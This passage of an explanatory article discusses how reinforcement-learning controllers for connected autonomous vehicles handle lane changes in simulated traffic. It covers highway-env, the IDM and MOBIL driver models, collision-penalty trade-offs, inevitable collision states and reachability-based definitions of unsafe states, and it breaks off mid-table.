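# Unknown unsafe states in simulated traffic and the design of safety constraints for learning vehicles

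## Learning to change lanes in simulated traffic

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Researchers often train CAVs to change lanes by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Because errors can cause collisions, the training takes place in simulated traffic. The trained controllers usually drive well but sometimes crash. An obvious remedy is a safety constraint, a rule that keeps the vehicle out of unsafe states. An unsafe state is a traffic situation in which a collision has happened or has become unavoidable. How well the rule works depends on how well its designers know which states are unsafe. These states are hard to identify in moving traffic because the danger of a situation depends on what the surrounding drivers do next.

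Much of this research concerns mixed traffic, where CAVs drive among human-driven vehicles (HDVs). The learning system does not control the HDVs. The simulator moves them with a driver model, a set of formulas that calculcates each vehicle's acceleration and lane changes from the distances and speeds of the vehicles around it.

### Radio links and the three neighbours

Cameras, radar and lidar cover a car's immediate surroundings. In *Safe Lane-changing in Connected Autonomous Vehicles using Safety Supervisors*, a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, Lenka (2022) explains how a radio link adds to this. Other vehicles can transmit the manoeuvre commands they have received, their accelerations and their faults, and a car can learn of vehicles it cannot see. When someone far ahead brakes hard, a CAV several places back can begin to slow before the car in front of it shows brake lights.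 The sudden loss of a neighbour's signal also points to a severe fault. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, a review of the field, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) also describe links to roadside infrastructure and cloud servers. Onboard sensors remain the main source of information for split-second decisions, and the only source about an HDV that carries no transmitter.

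Hegde and Bouroche (2024) point out in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for safe lane changes by connected and autonomous vehicles* that lane changing is hard because the vehicle must take in fast-moving surroundings, decide and act within a very short time. Three neighbouring vehicles matter most. The leader, directly ahead, is usually the reason for changing lanes, and it stays an obstacle until the car is clear of the old lane. The new leader, ahead in the target lane, limits how much room the car can gain. The new follower is behind the gap, and its driver must adjust to a lane change they did not choose.

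Suppose the ego vehicle, the one making the decision, travels in the right lane of a two-lane motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Its leader is 40 m ahead and travels at 20 m/s. In the left lane, the new leader would be 70 m ahead and the new follower 30 m behind, both travelling at 25 m/s. Distances are measured from centre to centre and each car is 5 m long, so the ego vehicle will hit its leader in 7 seconds if neither car changes speed or lane. It can brake or pull out in front of the new follower, which is 1.2 seconds behind it.

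### One decision, step by step

A widely used simulator for such decisions is highway-env, which Edouard Leurent released in 2018 and which the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software for reinforcement learning, now hosts. At each step the learning program, or agent, receives an observation: a table of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. For the scene above, relative to the ego vehicle and with lanes 4 m wide (negative y is to the left), it contains these rows:

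| Vehicle | x (m) | y (m) | x-speed (m/s) | y-speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| New leader | 70 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| New follower | −30 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The default table has five rows, including one for the ego vehicle, and an extra column that marks whether a row holds a real vehicle or only zeros. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, the option to include vehicles behind is off by default. The bottom row then disappears, and the agent decides on a lane change without data on the car it would cut off. No setting adds a column for how hard the driver behind is willing to brake. Hua and colleagues distinguish the state, which fully describes the environment, from an observation, which may leave parts of it out.

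The agent then picks one of five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, go faster, go slower, or idle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, these actions set targets, and lower-level controllers determine how the vehicle reaches them. The foundation's *Control* page shows that the controllers set acceleration in proportion to the difference between target speed and current speed. To steer, they convert the distance from the centre of the target lane into a sideways speed, then into a heading, and finally into an angle of the front wheels.

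The simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and returns a number, the reward, together with the next observation. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, here a neural network that outputs a probability for each of the five actions. Training aims at a high return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

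With γ = 0.99 and five decisions per second, a reward ten seconds from now is weighted at about 61% of an immediate one. In the actor-critic methods common in this field, a second output of the network estimates the expected return from the current observation. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than this estimate.

An agent can only learn whether an action is good or bad by trying it, so it explores by drawing actions at random from the policy's probabilities. Early in training, these probabilities are close to even, and the agent will steer left into an occupied lane because it happened to draw "left". The basic method does not prevent this, either early in training or later.

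The developers of a simulation choose what counts as a failure. In the source code of the highway scenario, which the Farama Foundation publishes, an episode (one run of the simulation) ends when the ego vehicle crashes or the time is up, by default after 40 seconds. A collision between two HDVs does not end the episode, even if the ego vehicle's lane change caused it, and a faster variant of the scenario does not check for such collisions.

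### Several learners on one road

When more than one CAV learns at once, the problem becomes multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of vehicles, and six CAVs with five actions each have 15,625 combinations at every step. Each vehicle's environment also changes as the others learn. If the new follower in the scene above is a learning CAV, it may brake readily early in training but hold its speed a few thousand episodes later. The same lane change from the same observation then has a different outcome, and what the ego vehicle had learned about it is out of date.

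Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, applied MARL to merging, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They modified highway-env to simulate a 520 m road with a 100 m merge lane and up to six CAVs and five HDVs. Each CAV observed at most the five nearest vehicles within 150 m. All CAVs shared one policy network, so each learned from the others' experience, and each received the average of its own reward and those of the CAVs near it. A reward averaged over all CAVs on the road would have reflected little of the effect of a single vehicle's action, and the version that used it failed to learn the task in the densest traffic.

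Later that year, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the design to lane changing on a two-lane highway. It added passenger comfort to the reward and varied how considerate the simulated human drivers were, since earlier work had given them all the same temperament. In 2022, Lenka adapted the merging code for lane changing to see which safety methods could be added to it.

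### How the simulated human drivers move

In all three projects the HDVs follow a pair of formulas from traffic physics. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) governs acceleration within a lane. On the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page it reads, with g for the gap the driver wants and d for the gap the driver has:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/d)²], where g = d₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The first part accelerates the car towards its desired speed v₀. The second part brakes it when the gap is too small. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance d₀ (10 m in the simulator, including one car length), a time gap T of 1.5 seconds, and a term that grows with Δv, the speed at which the car closes in on its leader. The comfortable acceleration a is 3 m/s², and the comfortable deceleration b is 5 m/s².

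Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the model in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* and showed that it qualitatively reproduces several kinds of traffic jam recorded on German freeways. These results are good evidence about how jams form and spread, but they provide hardly any evidence about what drivers do in the last two seconds before a crash, which is what matters for safety constraints.

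Lane changes follow a rule named MOBIL, for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", which Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, present as an addition to any of a wide class of car-following models. It has two conditions. The safety condition limits the braking that the move imposes on the new follower:

new follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −b_safe

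The incentive condition requires the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor p times the gains (or losses) of the new follower and the old follower, to exceed a threshold. At p = 1, the followers' gains and losses count as much as the driver's own. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* sets p to 0, so the incentive condition ignores the followers' gains and losses. It also sets the threshold to 0.2 m/s² and b_safe to 2 m/s², and lets each HDV consider a lane change once per second.

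In the ego vehicle's place, an HDV with a desired speed of 30 m/s would have an IDM acceleration of −6.0 m/s² behind its slow leader and +0.2 m/s² in the left lane, a gain of 6.2 m/s², which is far above the threshold. But the new follower, 30 m back with the same desired speed, would have to brake at 6.0 m/s². This exceeds the default limit of 2 m/s², so the HDV would stay in its lane.

Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 9 m/s², which is close to the hardest braking tyres can manage on a dry road. At that limit, the same HDV changes lanes. Only a fully polite driver would still stay put, because the follower's loss of 6.8 m/s² outweighs the driver's own gain and there is no car behind in the old lane to benefit. In the simulator's current code, no HDV brakes harder than 6 m/s², so a limit of 9 m/s² allows lane changes after which IDM prescribes harder braking than the car will apply.

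Another gap in the driver model is that MOBIL uses IDM to calculate the new follower's braking even if that vehicle does not obey IDM. When an HDV cuts in ahead of a learning CAV, the check is based on the CAV braking as IDM prescribes, but a half-trained CAV may well speed up instead. Chen and colleagues also found that MOBIL does not account for the end of a merge lane, so HDVs sometimes get stuck on the ramp. They added 5% random noise to the HDVs' acceleration and steering, which makes the traffic less regular but does not change the HDVs' driving rules.

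Two scenes with identical positions and speeds can unfold differently because one constant in the driver model differs. The observation does not include that constant, which affects how an unsafe state should be defined.

### The reward and the price of a crash

In the lane-changing controller of Zhou and colleagues, safety enters only through the reward, a weighted sum at every step:

reward = 200 × collision + 4 × headway + 1 × speed + 1 × comfort

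The collision term is −1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. The headway term is the logarithm of the ratio of the time headway (the gap ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed) to a threshold, so it is negative when the car follows too closely. The speed term rises from 0 at the minimum speed to 1 at the maximum. The comfort term is −1 for a lane change and another −1 for harsh acceleration or braking. The printed formula subtracts this negative term, which would make it a bonus, but the surrounding text shows that it is meant as a penalty. Chen and colleagues use the same weights for collision, headway and speed, set the headway threshold to 1.2 seconds and the speed range to 10 to 30 m/s, and include a penalty for waiting on the ramp.

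With those constants, the ego vehicle earns 1.2 points per step for headway behind the slow leader and would earn 3.4 behind the new one. The speed term is equal at first, so changing lanes incurs a single one-point penalty and then earns 2.2 more points per step than staying, at five steps per second.

This sum leaves out the new follower because the headway term covers only the gap ahead. If that follower is a CAV, its reward enters the ego vehicle's local average, and its own headway term drops from 4.8 to 0 when the ego vehicle moves in. The average over the two vehicles falls, so the ego vehicle no longer gains from changing lanes. If the follower is an HDV, it has no reward to average, and the ego vehicle loses no reward by cutting it off unless the two collide.

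A collision subtracts 200 points, a penalty the agent can trade against other rewards. For example, if an action gains 1 point and carries a 0.1% risk of a crash, the expected loss is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 points. This is less than the gain, so an agent that maximises its return should learn to take the action. Including the rewards forfeited when a crash ends the episode changes little. The controller of Zhou and colleagues averaged 58 points per episode in light traffic, and adding all 58 to the penalty raises the expected loss to about 0.26 points.

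An agent that takes an action with this small risk at each of the 100 steps of an episode crashes in 9.5% of episodes. On average it still collects about 95 points, and its expected penalty is 19.

Raising the crash penalty lowers the highest crash risk at which an action is worthwhile, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. With a penalty of 200, an action worth 1 point is worthwhile on average only if the crash risk is below 0.5%. With a penalty of 10,000, the risk must be below 0.01%. Capping the expected number of crashes, another common method, also allows some crashes.

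A very low collision penalty can give a vehicle a reason to crash. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page advises against negative rewards altogether, since an agent that expects only losses may do best by crashing to end the episode. The headway term can produce such losses. At 25 m/s and half the threshold headway, a vehicle loses about 2 points per step, so with a collision weight of 10, it loses as many points in five such steps as in a crash.

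Chen and colleagues tried collision weights from 10 to 10,000 in medium traffic. The collision rate was 0.1 at a weight of 10 and zero from 100 upwards, while the average speed fell from 24.77 to 23.62 m/s. In a second set of results from the same paper, however, the controller with weight 200 had a collision rate of 0.07 in medium traffic and 0.16 in heavy traffic when it ran without a safety supervisor, a component that checks the policy's actions and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The average speed of 24.08 m/s in the first experiment exactly matches that of a run with the supervisor on, so the whole first experiment was probably run that way. If so, it shows little about what a penalty achieves alone.

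The unsupervised crash rates are more informative. They come from 30 test episodes for each of three random seeds, so a rate of 0.16 represents about 14 crashes, and the exact figure is unreliable. Still, many crashes clearly occurred despite the penalty. Three other learning algorithms, trained on a reward averaged over all CAVs, did worse in heavy traffic, with rates between 0.18 and 0.52.

The early evidence on lane changing itself is thinner. Zhou and colleagues compared controllers by average return and gave no collision rates. A multi-agent form of deep Q-learning had a higher average return than their own method in medium and heavy traffic (48.5 against 32.6 in heavy traffic), but they preferred their method because its returns varied about a third as much. A return combines speed, comfort and crashes into one number, so we can't tell from either figure how often the cars collided.

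The designers of these systems did forbid some actions outright. Chen and colleagues put a mask on the policy. When the ego vehicle is already in the leftmost lane, the program replaces the network's score for "left" with a huge negative number, which reduces the probability of that action to practically zero, however large the reward for it. The program does the same for speeding up at maximum speed and slowing down at minimum speed. The mask works because the road layout and the speed limits determine in advance which actions are invalid. Nobody has such a list for collisions with moving vehicles. Lenka looked for a supervisor to add to the lane-changing controller and concluded that the existing ones could not be applied directly, because the unsafe states were not known beforehand. What must a designer know about traffic to forbid its dangerous states instead of penalizing them?

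## What makes a traffic state unsafe

A designer has to define unsafe states before forbidding them. Researchers use "unsafe" for four kinds of state: a collision, a state from which a collision is inevitable, a state from which a particular controller will crash, and a state that breaks a rule such as a minimum following distance. A constraint based on one definition can allow states that are unsafe under another.

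### A stationary car 50 metres ahead

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a stationary car is in its lane, 50 m from its front bumper. The ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and, to keep things simple, reacts at once. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs

stopping distance = v² / (2a)

which is 900/16, or about 56 m. Braking alone will not prevent a collision.

If the next lane is free, the ego vehicle can avoid the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², this takes √(2 × 2/4) = 1 second, during which the car travels 30 m forward. It clears the obstacle with 20 m to spare, so the state is safe. Steering the other way for another second stops the sideways movement, leaving the car 4 m from where it began, in the middle of the next lane. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek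 and Althoff calculate swerving time with a similar formula, add a reaction time, and then check that the adjacent lane has enough room.

If another car is in the next lane, level with the ego vehicle and equally fast, the sidestep would end in that car's side, so only braking remains. After 50 m of braking, the ego vehicle is still travelling at √(900 − 2 × 8 × 50) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, and hits the stationary car. The state with 50 m left is therefore unsafe, and the collision had already become inevitable 6 m before it, about a fifth of a second earlier. The ego vehicle's position, speed and brakes are the same as in the case without the car alongside.

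### Collisions and inevitable collisions

The failure set contains the states in which a failure has already happened, and the designer decides what counts as a failure. For road vehicles it is usually a collision, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an aviation example in which the failure is two aircraft coming within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that the US aviation authority requires.

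With a car in the next lane, the ego vehicle 50 m from the obstacle is not yet in the failure set, although nothing can save it. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave such situations their name. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, writes the definition as follows:

s is an inevitable collision state if and only if, for every φ in Φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision state.

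Here Φ contains every sequence of steering, braking and acceleration that the vehicle can physically carry out from now on, and φ(s, t) is the state that φ leads to at time t. The state is safe if at least one of these sequences never ends in a collision.

The same idea has other names. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, uses that phrase for the whole set of such states and points out that it grows with the square of the speed, because stopping distance does. The ego vehicle needs 56 m to stop from 30 m/s, but only 14 m from 15 m/s. In reinforcement learning, the engineer has to specify which states are violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls any other state "irrecoverable" if it leads to a violation whatever the agent does.

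The example also shows why a program cannot establish that a state is safe by checking neighbouring vehicles one at a time. The ego vehicle could avoid the stationary car alone by sidestepping it, and the car in the next lane alone by staying in its own lane, but the two together make the collision inevitable. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, illustrates this with a robot between the closing plates of a trash compactor. When a second moving plate follows the first, there are positions from which the robot could escape either plate alone but not both.

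Nobody can test infinitely many control sequences of infinite length, so Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, test a finite selection. If at least one of the selected manoeuvres avoids a collision, the state is safe. If none does, the program labels the state an inevitable collision state, which is cautious because an untested manoeuvre might have worked. For example, a program that tested only braking would wrongly apply this label to a state in which the car could avoid a collision only by steering into a free lane.

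Braking has another weakness in moving traffic, since a car that has stopped safely can still be hit from behind. Parthasarathi and Fraichard add manoeuvres in which the vehicle matches the speed and direction of a moving object and then copies its movements, because two vehicles with no relative speed do not collide. For a lane change, this means reaching the speed of the target lane. But to copy another vehicle, the program needs information about its future motion, and their car-like example assumes that every moving object keeps a constant velocity.

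### States that only some controllers survive

From an inevitable collision state, no possible controller can prevent a collision. A particular controller, such as a trained policy, usually also crashes from states where another controller could avoid a crash. For example, a policy that has only learned to brake will hit the stationary car from 50 m away even when the next lane is free.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which the policy satisfies all constraints forever with probability 1. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "largest feasible set" for the states from which at least one policy does this. This set contains every policy's feasible set.

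Hao and colleagues compared five learned controllers on a simulated vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, starting from 15 combinations of distance and speed. Two controllers met the physical stopping condition from all 15. The other three violated it from at least one, although the first two controllers' results show that stopping in time was possible. The two successful controllers had costs 1% and 39% above the optimum on average, so a controller could avoid the crash and still drive close to optimally.

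Human drivers show the same gap between what a car can do and what its driver does. *Highway traffic data* (2019) cites a test-track study of 64 initially distracted drivers who were warned about 33 m before a collision, while travelling at about 55 km/h. Only a quarter avoided the collision. The figures imply that the obstacle was stationary or nearly so. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs less than 15 m to stop from that speed, so the state was unsafe for most of the drivers even though the car could have stopped in time.

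When unsafe states are collected by watching a learning agent crash, the results depend on the agent's policy at that stage of training. Because the agent explores at random, it can crash from almost any state in dense traffic, and its feasible set is close to empty. Many of the states that preceded its crashes may have been harmless for a better driver.

### Headway and time to collision

Engineers often avoid the question of what is inevitable by setting a limit on a quantity that is easy to measure. One is the time headway, which the rewards of the learned controllers already include. Another is based on how fast the gap is closing:

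time to collision = gap / closing speed

According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), time to collision dates back to work by Hayward in 1972 and is the most widely used measure of how critical a situation is. It requires choosing a threshold below which a situation counts as critical, and its simple version assumes that both vehicles keep their speed. Time headway does not account for the lead vehicle's motion, as *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) notes.

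With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, the two measures give these values:

| Situation ahead | Time headway | Time to collision | Can the ego vehicle avoid a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car at 50 m, next lane free | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | Yes, by steering |
| Stationary car at 50 m, next lane occupied | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | No |
| Leader at 50 m, also at 30 m/s | 1.7 s | None | Yes |
| Leader at 10 m, also at 30 m/s | 0.3 s | None | Depends on how the leader brakes and how fast the ego vehicle reacts |

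Neither measure can distinguish the first two rows at any threshold, because neither includes the next lane. In the last row, time to collision gives no warning because the gap is not closing. But if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same half a second later, the ego vehicle needs 15 m more than the leader to stop, so it hits the leader. If a radio message lets the ego vehicle brake at the same moment and equally hard, the 10 m gap is enough.

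The merging controller of Chen and colleagues uses a headway threshold of 1.2 seconds. The headway in the second row is above this threshold, so the headway term in the reward would give the ego vehicle about 1.3 points even though a crash at 36 km/h is already certain, and the penalty would come only on impact.

A minimum headway is still useful because it takes little computation, and keeping a longer distance prevents many inevitable collision states. But a vehicle can break the rule and still be able to avoid a collision, or collide despite obeying it.

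### What a safety check must take into account

Fraichard's 2007 paper sets out three criteria for deciding on a motion safely. A robot should consider its own dynamics, consider the future behaviour of the objects around it, and reason over an infinite time horizon. A lane change can be unsafe if the vehicle fails to meet any one of these criteria.

An ego vehicle travelling at 25 m/s is about to move into the left lane, where a stationary queue begins 35 m ahead. A check that ignores the vehicle's dynamics allows the move because the 35 m before the queue is empty. But the vehicle needs 39 m to stop, so it hits the queue at about 8 m/s unless it can get back into its old lane.

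Suppose instead that the left lane is clear ahead, but a car is approaching from behind at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and is 25 m away when the ego vehicle finishes changing lanes. A program that treats every object as stationary detects no danger from a car behind. For a moving object, Fraichard replaces the vehicle's speed in the stopping formula with the closing speed, here 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s², it needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m to match the speed of the car behind. It has only 25 m, so the faster car hits it about two seconds later unless one of them moves out of the way or the driver behind brakes.

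Pek and Althoff give an example of a time horizon that is too short. In their simulation, a car overtakes a slower one and returns to its lane behind another vehicle. They planned two versions of the manoeuvre, each 3.5 seconds long, that ended at 10.3 and 11.1 m/s. Both were free of collisions, so a planner that checked only those 3.5 seconds would have accepted both. But only the slower version left the car able to stop behind the vehicle in front, whatever that vehicle did within the assumed limits. After the faster version, the car was too close and too fast to guarantee this.

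Many situations do not need an infinite horizon. Fraichard notes that in a static environment, looking ahead for the time the vehicle takes to stop is enough. His 2014 paper replaces the infinite horizon with a minimum, the time needed to decide plus the time needed to escape. In the first version of the 50 m example, the collision is 1.67 seconds away and the sidestep takes 1 second. This leaves the controller at most 0.67 seconds to decide, and a program that looks ahead for less than a second will detect the obstacle too late to avoid it.

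Fraichard applied the criteria to three navigation methods used in museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and each method violated at least one criterion. Two treated moving people as stationary, and the third ignored collisions beyond a fixed horizon. Yet the machines had moved through crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that people had avoided the machines. The simulated human drivers in highway-env also brake for a car that cuts in, so a low crash rate there may be due as much to their driver model as to the learned policy.

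### What the other drivers are assumed to do

The formal definition of an inevitable collision state has no variable for the other drivers. Whether φ(s, t) is a collision depends on where they are at time t, but the definition takes their motion as given. Real drivers can choose how to move, so the definition must specify how their choices relate to the ego vehicle's.

In a simplified example, the ego vehicle's lane is blocked ahead, it is too late to stop, and another car is alongside in the next lane. The ego vehicle can either pull in ahead of that car or drop back and pull in behind it. The other car can either speed up or slow down.

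| | Neighbour speeds up | Neighbour slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle pulls in ahead | Collision | Clear |
| Ego vehicle pulls in behind | Clear | Collision |

In the table, every ego action has some neighbour behaviour that causes a collision, but no single neighbour behaviour causes a collision for every ego action. The state is therefore unsafe if the definition of unsafe allows the neighbour's behaviour to depend on the ego action, and safe if the definition requires one behaviour that works against all of them. The two definitions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", which determines who has to commit first, the ego vehicle under the first definition and the neighbour under the second.

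Control engineers usually answer with the backward reachable tube. In the version of Bansal and colleagues, the ego vehicle's control is a, the others follow a strategy γ, and the tube over a given time horizon is

{ x : there is a γ such that, for every a, the system enters the failure set at some time within the horizon }

A strategy is a rule for responding to the ego vehicle's controls. It may use the controls up to the present moment but not future ones, so its responses to two ego plans must be identical for as long as the plans are. In the dilemma, a neighbour with such a strategy slows down as soon as the ego vehicle does, so it need not guess. If the neighbour can respond strongly enough, the state lies in the tube.

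Some papers state the definition more loosely. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) puts "there is a disturbance" before "for every control" and doesn't mention a strategy. Read literally, this order means the neighbour commits to its action before the vehicle chooses a control, which gives a smaller unsafe set. Paudel and Borquez (2026) use similar shorthand in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* but state that the disturbance represents a response to the control.

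Arranged from the smallest unsafe set to the largest, the possible definitions are:

| A state is unsafe if a collision follows | The dilemma state is |
|---|---|
| for every ego action and every behaviour of the others | Safe |
| for every ego action, if the others behave as predicted | Safe |
| for some fixed behaviour of the others, whatever the ego vehicle does | Safe |
| for some reacting strategy of the others, whatever the ego vehicle does | Unsafe, if the neighbour can respond strongly enough |
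| for every ego action, given some behaviour chosen to suit that action | Unsafe |

Each set contains all the sets above it, provided the behaviour predicted in the second row is one that other road users are allowed. The second row is the inevitable collision state as originally defined.

Radio links between vehicles can change whether a state is unsafe. If a neighbouring CAV broadcasts its next manoeuvre before the ego vehicle acts, and then keeps to it, the ego vehicle can choose the gap that will be open. This doesn't work with HDVs, which don't commit to a manoeuvre in advance.

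A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can be in the failure set at exactly the end of the horizon, while a backward reachable tube contains those from which it can be there at any time up to the end. A safety constraint needs the tube because the equations of motion alone don't prevent two cars from driving through each other. A car that crashes after two seconds may be clear of the other vehicle after three, so a set computed for a three-second horizon could miss the crash.

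The choice of behaviours matters as much as the order. The most cautious option is to assume that other vehicles may make any motion they are physically capable of. Fraichard's 2014 paper explains that this fails over an infinite horizon because the region each vehicle might occupy grows until it covers the whole road, making every state an inevitable collision state. A constraint based on this assumption would forbid driving. Designers therefore have to either assume limits on what other vehicles will do, as the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does by capping how hard the vehicle in front brakes, or offer a weaker safety guarantee.

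Fraichard describes one such weaker guarantee, passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the ego vehicle will be at rest. This only requires looking ahead until the vehicle has stopped. If every vehicle met this guarantee, there would be no collisions. However, a car that stops in a live motorway lane and is then hit from behind has still met it.

All these definitions assume that the vehicle knows its state exactly. Paudel and Borquez address the case where it has only an estimate. In the example with the occupied lane, the boundary between safe and unsafe lies 56.25 m from the obstacle. If the sensors indicate 58 m with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2 m, there is a 19% chance that the car has already crossed it. Their method enlarges the unsafe set more when the estimate is less certain. In simulation, it nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred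 when a safety filter treated the estimate as exact. The guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the chance of a failure during a whole drive can be higher.

### Probabilities of collision

Instead of limiting what others may do, a designer can estimate how likely each behaviour is. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, assign a state the collision probability that remains when the ego vehicle chooses its best manoeuvre:

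PCS(s) = 1 − (highest probability of survival over all ego manoeuvres)

PCS stands for probabilistic collision state. Suppose that in the 50 m example the driver in the next lane makes room in 30% of cases. Braking then always leads to a collision, and steering leads to one in 70% of cases, so the state has a value of 0.7. Althoff and colleagues prove that when the future motion of all other objects is known, the value is 1 exactly for the inevitable collision states.

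The calculation divides the future into short intervals, finds the probability of surviving each one, and multiplies these probabilities. Within each interval, it counts only the most dangerous object, which can understate the risk. For example, two independent objects that each carry a 20% risk count as 20%, although their combined risk is 36%. Multiplying across intervals can overstate the risk, because the same misjudged position may count as a new risk in each interval. The result is a useful estimate, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk.

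The probability that a traffic state leads to a collision depends partly on how others respond. In simulations, a slow robot that could only brake approached three moving objects. In one scene, the collision probability was 40% if the objects ignored the robot and 18% if they tried to avoid it with varying effort, though the robot's state and abilities were the same in both cases. Over many random scenes, the average relative reduction reached 48% at some distances. Someone must also decide how high the collision probability has to be for a state to count as unsafe.

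The 50 m example can switch between unsafe and safe in similar ways. With the next lane occupied, the state is unsafe for an ego vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². At 9 m/s², about the limit on a dry road, it would stop just as it reached the obstacle. If the driver alongside immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the neighbouring car drops back 11 m before the ego vehicle reaches the obstacle, and a sidestep becomes possible again.

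Whether a traffic state is unsafe depends on the vehicle's abilities and the assumed behaviour of the other drivers. According to *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the failure set and the system's dynamics together uniquely determine which states are safe and which are irrecoverable. The dynamics are just those of the car when it faces a wall alone, but in traffic they also include the reactions of every driver nearby.

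## Why the unsafe states of moving traffic are not known beforehand

To forbid unsafe states from the first day of training, a designer has to know them before the vehicle starts to learn. Lenka and Bouroche (2023), in *Safe Lane-Changing in CAVs Using External Safety Supervisors*, think that this is too much to ask for lane changing. They list five requirements for a safety supervisor in mixed traffic:

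- It should work with several learning vehicles, and scale to a large number of them.
- It should allow for vehicles that the learning system does not control.
- It should work with discrete actions such as "move to the left lane".
- It should not require prior information about unsafe states, "as the simulation is very dynamic".
- It should not require a recovery policy, a separate controller that brings the vehicle back to safe states.

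None of the four kinds of supervisor they reviewed met all five.

Lenka and Bouroche assert the reason for the requirement about unsafe states and do not derive it. The closest they come to an argument is the remark that human-driven vehicles are moving obstacles, while the simpler environments in which others had tested supervisors contain static ones. Movement alone is not enough, though. A car heading for a wall also moves, and a single formula gives all its unsafe states. A fuller argument would need five premises about traffic:

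1. There are too many combinations of positions and speeds to tabulate.
2. The number and identity of the vehicles nearby keep changing.
3. Whether a state is unsafe depends on what the other drivers will do.
4. Other CAVs change their behaviour while they learn.
5. Each vehicle observes only part of the scene.

All five are true of the simulation that Lenka and Bouroche describe. But they make the unsafe states "unknown" in different senses, and designers can work around most of them.

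### Too many states to list

In Lenka's simulation, each CAV receives four numbers for each of five surrounding vehicles: its position and speed along the road, and its position and speed across it. A table that distinguishes ten values of each of these 20 numbers has 10²⁰ cells. Marking every cell as safe or unsafe would take 12.5 million terabytes of storage, and a computer that classified a billion cells per second would need about 3,200 years.

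Ten values per number is also too coarse. If the vehicle observes 150 m of road in each direction, as in the merging study by Chen and colleagues, each step in distance covers 30 m. A car at 30 m/s needs 56 m to stop, so a cell that runs from 30 to 60 m contains both safe and unsafe distances to a stationary obstacle. A hundred values per number would give 10⁴⁰ cells. Sorting the neighbours so that the table ignores their order reduces the number of cells by a factor of only about 120.

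The vehicles cannot fill in the table by driving either. Lenka trained two CAVs for 1,000 episodes of at most 20 seconds. At five decisions per second, this gives at most 200,000 observations, or one for every 500 trillion cells of the coarse table.

Exact computation runs into the same growth. The standard method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the collisions. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it for discrete time steps k, up to a last step K, as

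V(x, K) = ℓ(x)

V(x, k) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) ] }

The safety margin ℓ(x), for example the distance to the nearest vehicle, is zero or negative in the failure set. The ego vehicle chooses u to keep the value V high, the other vehicles choose d to lower it, and f gives the next state. States where V is zero or negative are unsafe.

The case of a car braking at 8 m/s² towards a stationary obstacle shows how this works. The table gives the distance below which the car will hit the obstacle within one, two or three seconds despite full braking:

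| Speed | Within 1 s | Within 2 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| 16 m/s | 12 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| 24 m/s | 20 m | 32 m | 36 m |

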